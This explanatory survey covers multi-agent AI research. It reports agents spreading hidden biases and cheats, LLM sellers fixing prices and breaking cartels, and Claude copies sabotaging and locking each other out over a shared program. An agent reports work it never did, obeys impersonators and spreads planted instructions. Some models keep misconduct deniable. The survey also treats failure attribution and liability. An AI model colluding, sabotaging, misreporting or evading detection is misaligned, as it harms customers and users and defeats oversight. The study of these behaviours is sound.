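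*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread because agents adopt them and persuade others. In one experiment, the researchers primed one of six agents on a shared programming project to promote a cause. When the cause was whale welfare, several others adopted it and began writing software to translate whale calls. In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent saved it to a file. Some ideas lasted through ten meetings, but others changed until little of the original message was left.

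Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones, and agents with no task of their own were more susceptible than busy ones. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune. Some warned agents persuaded others to delete the idea from their files. The methods used to spread ideas failed on a copy of Moltbook, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". That is a fair reading of their results, though a determined attacker might find more persuasive messages than their automated search did.

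Warnings also reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments, especially when they came early. After an honest agent had named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 out of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

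A warning is less likely to help if the agents can't see what is spreading. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a hidden bias, such as a preference for lions, through text with no apparent connection to it. The bias passed along a chain of six agents, weakening at each step, even though none of the messages the researchers analysed mentioned lions. In a separate test, a similar method made later agents somewhat less truthful. The experiments used only small open models, and the link between the text and the bias was specific to each model. Mixing models should protect against this kind of spread, because an agent running on a different model would probably not pick up the bias.

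How agents are connected also affects how far bad behaviour spreads, but no single arrangement is safest. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) found that a bias planted in a central agent spread widely, while one planted in an agent at the edge hardly affected the centre. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that beliefs spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also connected to each other. Vaid's cheats spread slightly further in random networks, although the difference was too small to be sure of. Beliefs and cheats may spread differently because agents often need to hear a belief from several neighbours before they accept it, which is more likely in a cluster, but can learn a cheat from one working example. Links to distant parts of the network would then carry a cheat further.

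## When do agents collude, and when do they fight?

The agents that copied one another's cheats had nothing to gain from a teammate's failure, but agents do have something to gain from each other's failure when they sell competing products or their users want incompatible things. Sellers may collude to keep prices high when they should compete, and agents that should settle a disagreement may sabotage each other's work.

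### How a high price can last

Sellers collude explicitly when they communicate and agree on prices or on who will serve which customers, and tacitly when they keep prices high together without any such agreement. Suppose three agents run vending machines in the same building, and each buys drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Competition should push their prices down towards $1.50. If they message each other and settle on $2.15, they are colluding explicitly. Customers pay the same $2.15 if the collusion is tacit, with each agent charging that price only because it expects the others to slash their prices as soon as it charges less.

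High prices are hard to maintain because any one seller can profit by charging slightly less. Economists have worked out when undercutting isn't worthwhile. Suppose n identical sellers charge the price a monopolist would choose and split a total daily profit of M equally. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes nearly all the customers, and so nearly all of M, for one day. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

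The seller's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit that arrives tomorrow. If δ is 0.9, tomorrow's dollar is worth 90 cents today and a dollar the day after is worth 81 cents. An impatient seller has a low discount factor, and so does one that expects the market to close soon. A seller that keeps its price high can look forward to:

M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (M/n) ÷ (1 − δ)

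Undercutting doesn't pay if this is at least as much as M, the profit from one day with all the customers. Dividing both sides by M and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Sellers | Each one's share of a $120 daily profit | Lowest discount factor that sustains the price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | $40 | 0.67 |
| 8 | $15 | 0.875 |

Collusion is harder with eight sellers because each has less to lose by breaking the arrangement. A seller that earns $15 a day from colluding gives up much less than one that earns $60.

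A "day" in this calculation means the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. Agents can check each other's prices every minute, so a seller that undercuts may have the customers to itself for only a minute. A dollar received a minute from now is worth almost as much as a dollar now, which puts the discount factor close to 1 and makes collusion possible even among eight sellers.

But the formula doesn't predict that sellers will collude. The same eight could just as well compete every day, since no seller gains by raising its price alone. The formula also assumes that the market has no known last day. If sellers know which day is the last, they lose nothing by undercutting on it. They then have no reason to hold back the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so in theory they never collude. Experiments are needed to find out what agents actually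 do.

### From trial and error to language models

The best-known early experiments used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns in each situation, and gradually favours the best. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had these programs compete on price. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they couldn't communicate. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices, a milder response than the permanent price war in the formula.

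Other economists doubted that this was much of a threat in practice. *Artificial Collusion* examined Q-learning in detail and found that it could learn to collude only over periods too long to matter to a real company. Collusion also required competitors to commit to the same algorithm.

A language model can start setting prices without this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It couldn't send messages, and the researchers didn't tell it how customers would respond to prices or that its rival was also software. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and included nothing about cooperating.

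The researchers also varied the end of the opening instructions. In one version, they warned the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. They ran each version 21 times.

Under the paper's demand formula, two competing sellers of a product costing $1 would charge about $1.47, and a monopolist owning both would charge about $1.92. Agents given either version of the instructions charged more than the competitive price. Those told to protect profitability charged considerably more, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. The reminder that lower prices sell more gave the other agents no new information, because agents without it also answered, when asked, that this was true. A regulator who read the more harmful instructions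 would have seen only a request to make money.

The agents may have charged high prices partly because they feared a price war. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences in the agents' notes that mentioned a price war, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the team rewound the experiments to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent went on to charge substantially more. This is good evidence that the fear of a price war raised prices, but that fear probably wasn't the only cause, since the 239 sentences made up just 0.3% of the notes.

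GPT-4 is now an old model, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2. The pattern also held when the two sellers used different kinds of pricing software. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products colluded in another way, by dividing the market between them.

### Adding a private channel

In its August 2026 study of agent groups, Anthropic put three to eight Claude agents in a pricing game. Each bought the product for 10 and had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

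*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes much the same behaviour in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Every model tested used the message channel to negotiate minimum prices and then enforced them.

Anthropic also removed all direct communication from its game. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the matching alone doesn't prove it. Sellers with identical costs and products should also end up with identical prices when they compete fully, because nobody will buy from the more expensive one. To tell collusion from competition, we need to know how far above 10 the matched prices were, which Anthropic doesn't report.

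Agents that can communicate don't always cooperate. Anthropic had agents who could talk to each other play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all betray. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which badly reduced their rewards.

### A year of selling drinks

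In Vending-Bench Arena, a longer test, several models run vending machines at the same simulated location for a year. They can email and trade with one another, and customers almost always buy the cheapest drink. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has published results for several generations of models.

| Results published in 2026 | Models competing | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models |
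| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 always refused |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | The models agreed on minimum prices and then often broke the agreements |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

One episode from July closely follows the theory. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), the models were all paying $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14. If the three had each been selling ten bottles a day, Sol would have made a daily profit of $6.50 by keeping the agreement and $19.20 by taking all thirty sales.

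Opus 5 was a worse offender than Sol. It broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The rules of the test may have encouraged this. In a version run for Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company's work. An agent that expects to be ranked against its rivals gains from their losses as well as its own profits, so undercutting is more tempting than it is in the formula.

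In the June results reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena runs. In 24 further simulations, 12 per model, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine and Opus 4.8 in four. That difference isn't conclusive, since two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Part of it may also come from Fable 5 communicating more, since it sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. But its emails were also more than twice as likely to be attempts to coordinate.

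Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered the idea again, reasoning that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization". It formed cartels and still finished behind both of its rivals. A cartel has little effect when GPT-5.5 refuses to join and customers look for the lowest price, though Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 when each ran a business alone.

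Andon Labs' September test, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), is the strongest evidence against treating collusion as a fixed habit of capable models. None of the three models colluded, though all three still deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it hadn't paid for. The Arena part of the test had only four games with one set of competitors, so it can't show whether each model would also refuse an invitation from a more persistent partner.

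Agents' behaviour in a simulation may also not carry over to real businesses. Opus 4.8 reasoned in one run that "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim" and then raised its main drink prices by about 34%. A review of the model's documentation, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, compares such behaviour to lying in Diplomacy, a board game where players expect to deceive each other. On that view, an agent that fixes prices in an obvious game might not do so in a real shop. Refusals to collude might not carry over either. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it seemed to fear a penalty built into the simulation, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

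### What changed when Anthropic removed some training

Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour, and it left that training out of Opus 4.8.

Anderson writes that the bad behaviours then disappeared, and most did, but price-fixing continued. Andon Labs found none of the earlier lying or attempts to gain power over competitors, but Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often. It also frequently threatened agents with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed price, which is an explicit form of the punishment that sustains tacit collusion.

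Opus 4.8 was also a much worse trader than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to the missing training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower reasoning setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. At its highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the software had to summarise its earlier context more than twice as often.

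The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of removing the training. The improvement also didn't last, since both Fable 5 and Opus 5 proposed price-fixing later in the year.

### Why the same price isn't proof

Prices can move together without collusion. If the wholesale price of cola rises by 20 cents, competing vending machines will all raise their prices. An agent that matches another's price to avoid losing customers is competing. Two copies of the same model may also choose the same price because they reason the same way about the same figures.

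A price well above cost may be a mistake rather than a sign of collusion. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 charged much more than its rivals for a Coke and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". In Fish and colleagues' experiment, agents sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. A successful cartel would have no reason to do that, so some of the high prices probably came from poor judgement.

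A better test is how sellers respond when one of them cuts its price. Competing sellers respond only as far as it pays them to do so immediately. Colluding sellers may accept losses to punish the one that cut, and then return to the high price. Fish and colleagues found responses that were consistent with rewards and punishments and faded over several rounds. The pattern was stronger in the agents whose instructions had led to higher prices. Together with the altered notes, this is much better evidence of tacit collusion than matching prices.

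### What competition law prohibits

The distinction between agreement and parallel conduct is especially important in United States law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but not high prices as such. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct isn't enough to support a claim of conspiracy unless the claimant also presents facts that suggest an agreement. European Union law reaches somewhat further and also covers "concerted practices", in which companies make no formal agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing. It still allows a company to watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them.

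Managers who agree on a price and tell their agents to charge it break the law, just as they would if they used printed price lists. But if two companies each tell an agent to maximise profit, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, the agents may keep prices high without communicating. Customers are then worse off, but there may be no agreement for a court to find.

Recent cases mostly concern competitors that use the same software. In Gibson v. Cendyn Group (2025), a federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels didn't restrain trade by separately licensing the same pricing program. The Justice Department took a stricter view of the software company RealPage, which it sued in 2024 for using competing landlords' confidential information to recommend rents. In November 2025, the two sides proposed a settlement that would restrict the practice.

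Agents that negotiate a minimum price by message, as Anthropic's did, fall between these situations. The messages look like an agreement, but the companies may not have wanted one or known about it. Prosecutors have indicated that ignorance will be a poor excuse. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was talking about whether companies understand their own pricing technology, so his remark doesn't mean that parallel pricing is illegal.

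Agents leave unusually good evidence of their reasoning. Managers who collude tacitly rarely write down why they kept a price high, but an agent may write in every round that a price cut could start a price war. Such a note could show that the agent expected its rival to retaliate, but not that the two had agreed on prices.

### Three agents and one program

Agents in a cartel have found a way to serve their separate interests at their customers' expense, while agents in conflict have failed to find an arrangement they can all accept. Anthropic studied this with an experiment based on behavior it had seen from its agents in real use.

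Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. They had four hours, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one could succeed, because the program could end up in only one language. The sensible response was to stop and ask the people in charge which language they wanted.

But each agent saw its work repeatedly disappear for no apparent reason. All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. When an agent restored its version and added a program to protect it, the other agents saw that protection as an attack and responded with stronger measures. The agents automatically shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own malicious software as another agent's work.

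Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes with each model and sorted the results into four outcomes.

| Outcome | How the episode ended |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict was never resolved |

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models Anthropic discusses, ended in force or weren't settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. In many truces, agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" but that it had behaved badly itself.

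Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over whose version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned the jobs their users had given them. The contest was more peaceful than sabotage, but nobody had asked the agents to decide which user would get the program they wanted.

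### Why abler models weren't reliably more peaceful

Mythos 5's 98% covers only how each episode ended, so Anthropic doesn't conclude from it that conflict will disappear as models improve. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Those episodes count as truces even though the agents had used force. On a company's working computer, the lockout could already have done serious damage.

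An agent that is better at programming can also disable a rival faster. Whether it does so depends partly on whether it considers what the other agents are trying to do. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider this. But a more intelligent agent can also find better arguments for using force. A Mythos Preview agent considered that revoking the others' access could harm "real colleagues", then weighed this against the risk that an endless conflict would make the system unusable.

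The experiment did not test how agents from different companies would behave together. All three agents in each episode ran on the same model, so an agent inclined to offer a truce met others inclined to do the same. Mythos 5 might have more difficulty reaching a truce with an agent that never replies.

### Can training reduce both problems?

Agents need the same skills to reach a truce over a shared program as they do to run a cartel. In both cases, they must understand each other's aims, propose terms and keep their word. Training that rewards agents simply for reaching agreements could therefore make them better at both, even though a cartel works by harming someone outside the conversation.

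Anderson describes this tension as a problem for AI companies that train agents together. Training agents to cooperate may make them too willing to follow a group, and he points to OpenAI's suspicion that subagent training contributed to the unsanctioned coordination in July. Training them to compete may encourage them to exploit others and seek power over them. Making them harder to exploit could also make them more committed to their current goal, so that they fight over it or resist when people try to correct them.

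These predictions are reasonable, but the evidence for the last one is thin. Anthropic hasn't reported running the migration experiment on two versions of a model that differ only in their training against hostile agents. In the Arena, Claude formed more cartels with the training meant to make it a tougher trader than it did after Anthropic removed that training. The results therefore don't fit a simple split in which cooperation causes collusion and toughness causes conflict. One likely reason is that cartels are profitable, so an agent trained to make money has a reason to cooperate with its competitors as well as to cheat them.

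Removing such training may also make models less secure. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic suspects that the lack of practice against hostile agents was responsible. Anthropic has said it is working on training to improve Claude's business abilities while keeping its behaviour ethical.

Anderson argues that penalising collusion during training may teach a model to collude less visibly, if collusion still earns a high reward and the model loses points whenever a monitor detects it. Fable 5 already showed some tendency to keep its actions deniable. Andon Labs found that it would fix prices and lie but refused to commit insurance fraud, and cautiously suggests that it may have been avoiding the offences that were easiest to detect.

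## Who answers for a task that has passed through several agents?

Suppose the traveller can't get a refund for her late flight to Lisbon, which cost €240. Her assistant had left her noon deadline out of its request to the travel company's agent, which then had a booking agent buy the ticket. There are four separate questions about who is responsible, and they can have different answers.

| Question | Answer for the late flight |
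|---|---|
| Who caused the failure? | The assistant, which dropped the deadline |
| Who had authority to order the purchase? | The traveller, who had authorised only a trip that arrived by noon. The other two agents never saw that limit |
| Who could have prevented it? | The assistant, by checking the itinerary against her request; the travel agent, by asking when she had to arrive; or the traveller, by insisting on approving the ticket |
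| Who must pay? | The traveller, unless a contract or a law moves the loss to one of the companies |

The party that pays for a loss need not be the one that caused it, just as an insurer pays for a fire it didn't start. An AI agent that causes a loss can't be made to pay for it, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can owe money.

### How responsibility thins out along a chain

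Both agents after the assistant can say that they did as they were asked. Neither questioned its request, because the requests fell within what Tomašev and colleagues call the zone of indifference.

In aviation, an "authority gradient" is a gap in ability or rank wide enough to hinder communication. A senior pilot may overestimate what a junior one knows and explain too little, while the junior pilot may keep quiet about a doubt. A capable assistant could likewise leave out a detail it treats as obvious, and a weaker booking agent might not ask about it.

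Broad permissions make it even harder to tell who is responsible. If the assistant shares its own login with the other agents, the airline's records will show the same customer account no matter which of them bought the ticket.

The rest of the evidence is split between the assistant's company and the travel company, and neither has much reason to volunteer a record that might make it liable.

Dividing the loss equally can leave each company with too little reason to check for errors. Suppose one booking in 20 goes wrong at a cost of €240, so the expected loss is €12 per booking, and a €6 check would catch every error. A company that bore the whole loss would pay for the check. If three companies shared the loss equally, each would save only €4 by paying €6, so none would do it alone. They could split the cost of checking, but they would first have to negotiate an agreement.

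Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" in chains of delegation, especially where an action is irreversible. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get new authorization from a human. Since software can't pay damages, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability in practice.

### Six agents, twenty researchers and two weeks

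Responsibility can be hard to assign even when one laboratory holds all the records. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports on six agents that were given email accounts, file storage, control of their own virtual computers and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that many Moltbook agents use. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

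The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, and later the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the entire email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number included.

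A researcher also changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed this in the channel where they had been talking, because the researcher's permanent user ID hadn't changed. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name and deleted its own memory and settings files on the researcher's orders.

Ash also reported work it hadn't done. Another researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it got the researcher's approval to reset its whole email program and then said the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to set up the program again. An orchestrator that received such a report would have marked the job as finished.

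Agents could also spread harmful instructions to each other. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could edit the document, then began adding instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time at first, but it always complied once the researcher reworded the request. It removed people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent without being told to.

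In other cases the agents behaved well. One decoded a hidden message that a researcher wanted it to broadcast, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused to send the message. Ash wouldn't forge the sender of an email, and Jarvis wouldn't alter a bank account number in stored emails. The agent Doug taught another agent, Mira, how to download research papers, and changed its advice when it found that Mira's computer had different software.

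Some of the good behaviour was fragile. Doug warned Mira that a researcher seemed to be probing their files, and Mira promised to refuse such requests, but the team found no lasting record of the promise in Mira's memory. Both agents also received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They rejected the email, but they checked its claim by asking that same Discord account.

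The study can't show how often agents fail, because the researchers were looking for individual examples. They also gave the agents unusually wide access and ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let strangers talk to an agent directly.

Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be to blame for Ash resetting its email program: the researcher who asked, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted it, the developers of OpenClaw and the company that trained the model. Separating the four questions narrows the list. The researcher's request and Ash's choice of method caused the damage, and only the owner had authority to approve the reset. The people who set up the agent could have prevented it by supplying a tool for deleting emails or by blocking resets. The case against OpenClaw's developers is weak. Shapira and colleagues blame them for giving the agent unrestricted control of its computer,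 but the team had chosen that setting over the default.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Developers would like software to identify what caused a failure. The usual test of such software is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs published in 2025, in which experts marked the agent and the step at fault. The marked step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. In the Lisbon chain, it would be the assistant's message to the travel agent.

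Early methods had a language model look for the step that caused the failure by reading the whole record at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowing it by half. In results compiled by Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, all three methods found the right step in the shorter records less often than random guessing did.

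Liao and colleagues' own method traces how an error moves from step to step and looks separately for agents stuck in a loop. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) examine the handovers to determine whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired it. In one of their examples, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, so it was at fault for the mistake that reached the final answer.

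Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked current models for the answer. The last row of the table shows the best result from any of their models in each column.

| Method | Right agent, short records | Right agent, long records | Right step, short records | Right step, long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
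| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Best of the three early methods | 60% | 48% | 18% | 7% |
| Liao and colleagues | 67% | 74% | 50% | 33% |
| Guo and colleagues | 67% | 59% | 54% | 31% |
| Best current model, asked directly | 67% | 82% | 52% | 39% |

Software can now usually identify the right agent, but in long records it still picks the wrong step more often than the right one. The 39% is also uncertain because Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 long records, which would make it 11 correct answers.

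The researchers conclude that making models larger won't be enough, though their results are more encouraging. The small open models found the right step in at most 18% of the long records, whichever prompt the team used, while the commercial models found it in 25% to 39%. The researchers also found that small models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. One Qwen model named the right step in no more than 14% of the short records, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found it in 48%.

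Some reported scores are much higher. Guo and colleagues reached 81% on part of *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and then inserting a mistake, which is probably easier to notice than a natural one. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the purpose, and it found the right step 63% of the time on a different collection.

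Missing records account for part of the difficulty. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not what they received, and judge that at least 21% of its cases can't be reliably traced as a result. In their own collection of 220 failures, adding the agents' inputs and the system's design raised the share of correctly identified steps from 17% to 30%. If the agents belonged to separate companies, each company would hold only part of these records.

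Chen and colleagues also define fault differently. If one agent makes a mistake and another was supposed to catch it but didn't, they blame the second agent, since the task could still have been saved. On that definition, the travel agent would be at fault for the late flight if checking arrival times was part of its job. The experts who labelled their collection often disagreed at first about the step, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. A company that relies on such software in a dispute would therefore have to decide what counts as fault before asking how accurate it is.

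Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make the more basic objection that investigators can't tell from a finished record what caused a failure and what merely happened along the way. They want investigators to restore the system to an earlier moment, change one thing and let it run again. For the Lisbon trip, investigators would put the deadline back into the assistant's message and see whether the travel agent now chose the morning flight.

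Accurately replaying a run from a saved state is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state behaved identically to one another, but when tools failed 20% of the time, copies from 20 of the 24 states behaved differently from the original run. The saved files had left out the system's position in its random number sequence, and restoring that position fixed every case. If three companies were in the chain, all three would have to save and restore their systems together.

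### Proving who delegated what

A good record makes it easier to settle whether an agent had the authority to hand over a task, but a signed agent card doesn't provide one. *AIP* (2026) notes that agents declare their own identities on these cards and that nothing verifies this authority.

Several proposals would have each party sign a statement of what it is delegating, to whom, for how long and within what limits. Each statement adds to the one before, and no party can pass on more than it received. A chain for the Lisbon trip might look like this:

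| Signed by | Given to | Permission | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Assistant | Arrange travel to Lisbon, arriving by noon on Saturday | €900 | Friday |
| Assistant | Travel agent | Book flights and a hotel | €800 | Wednesday |
| Travel agent | Booking agent | Buy one return flight | €300 | In one hour |

Before selling the ticket, the airline's software would check that each signature came from the party named in the previous row, that no limit had increased, that nothing had expired and that the purchase satisfied every row. If the travel agent tried to authorise €1,000, the check would fail. A purchase of the late flight would also fail, because the assistant can't remove the noon deadline from the traveller's statement, even if it fails to repeat it. This works only if software can test the conditions and the airline agrees to test them.

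According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), existing login systems can record a chain of parties acting for one another, but they don't narrow the permissions at each step or take account of what an agent has already done. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no standard ready for real use could trace a long chain back to the original human in a way that every service along it could verify.

*AIP* proposes a token, a small signed file, that works with both MCP and A2A. Each agent adds a block with tighter limits, and the chain of blocks can record that the work is complete. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) applies a similar scheme to specialised agents booking a holiday, but does not settle how to cancel a permission after granting it. If the traveller calls off her trip, the booking agent still holds a valid token until it expires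 or the airline learns of the cancellation.

Two agents that share a €900 spending limit could each spend €600 without knowing about the other. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a central system that checks the organisation's own record of who may do what, sets the money aside and then issues a credential that works only once. The second request for €600 would fail because only €300 remained. Keeping passwords away from agents can also limit the damage. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary holds the login and makes the request on the agent's behalf.

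All these schemes depend on wide adoption. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it.

Even a perfect chain of signatures shows only that whoever held the keys approved the signed text. A thief may have stolen a key, or a planted instruction may have misled the agent that used it. The traveller may have approved a form she didn't read. As with agent cards, a valid signature also doesn't show whether the work was done well.

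Letting every seller trace a purchase to a named person also threatens her privacy, because sellers can combine their records to learn where she travels, what she buys and which assistants she uses. Someone booking a trip to a clinic has good reason to avoid that. The chain would also reveal the travel company's suppliers to its customers. Designers could reduce the problem by using a new identifier for each task and letting a trusted third party reveal the name only in a dispute. That third party would then hold a valuable list of who had bought what, which it would have to protect from hackers and governments.

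### What the law says so far

The word "agent" is misleading here because in law an agent is a person or company that acts for another. A computer program can't be one, according to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the leading American summary of the subject. The program is a tool, so its actions generally count as those of whoever uses it. The travel company, however, can be an agent in the legal sense.

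Contracts made by software are usually binding. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. So the airline can probably keep the traveller's €240. The Act lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave no chance to correct them. But it refers to errors by an individual, and it's doubtful whether that includes an error by the traveller's own software.

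She has a better argument under European package travel law. A company that sells a flight and hotel together is liable for errors made during the booking, except those attributable to the traveller. The outcome would then depend on whether her assistant's omission counts as hers. If the assistant is just her tool, the omission probably does count as hers, and her remaining claim is against the company that supplied the assistant, subject to its terms of service.

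Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved one company and its customer, so it doesn't show how three companies should divide a loss.

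California later put a similar principle into a statute that took effect in January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that someone else was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable, so the statute doesn't settle who is liable.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Shapira and colleagues report that some legal scholars would apply it to companies that develop AI systems. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, so it might help someone whose agent wiped her family photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as a wasted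 fare, and American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for such losses either.

The scholars also suggest unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a company give up profits it gained unfairly at someone else's expense. For one ticket, that might be the travel company's commission.

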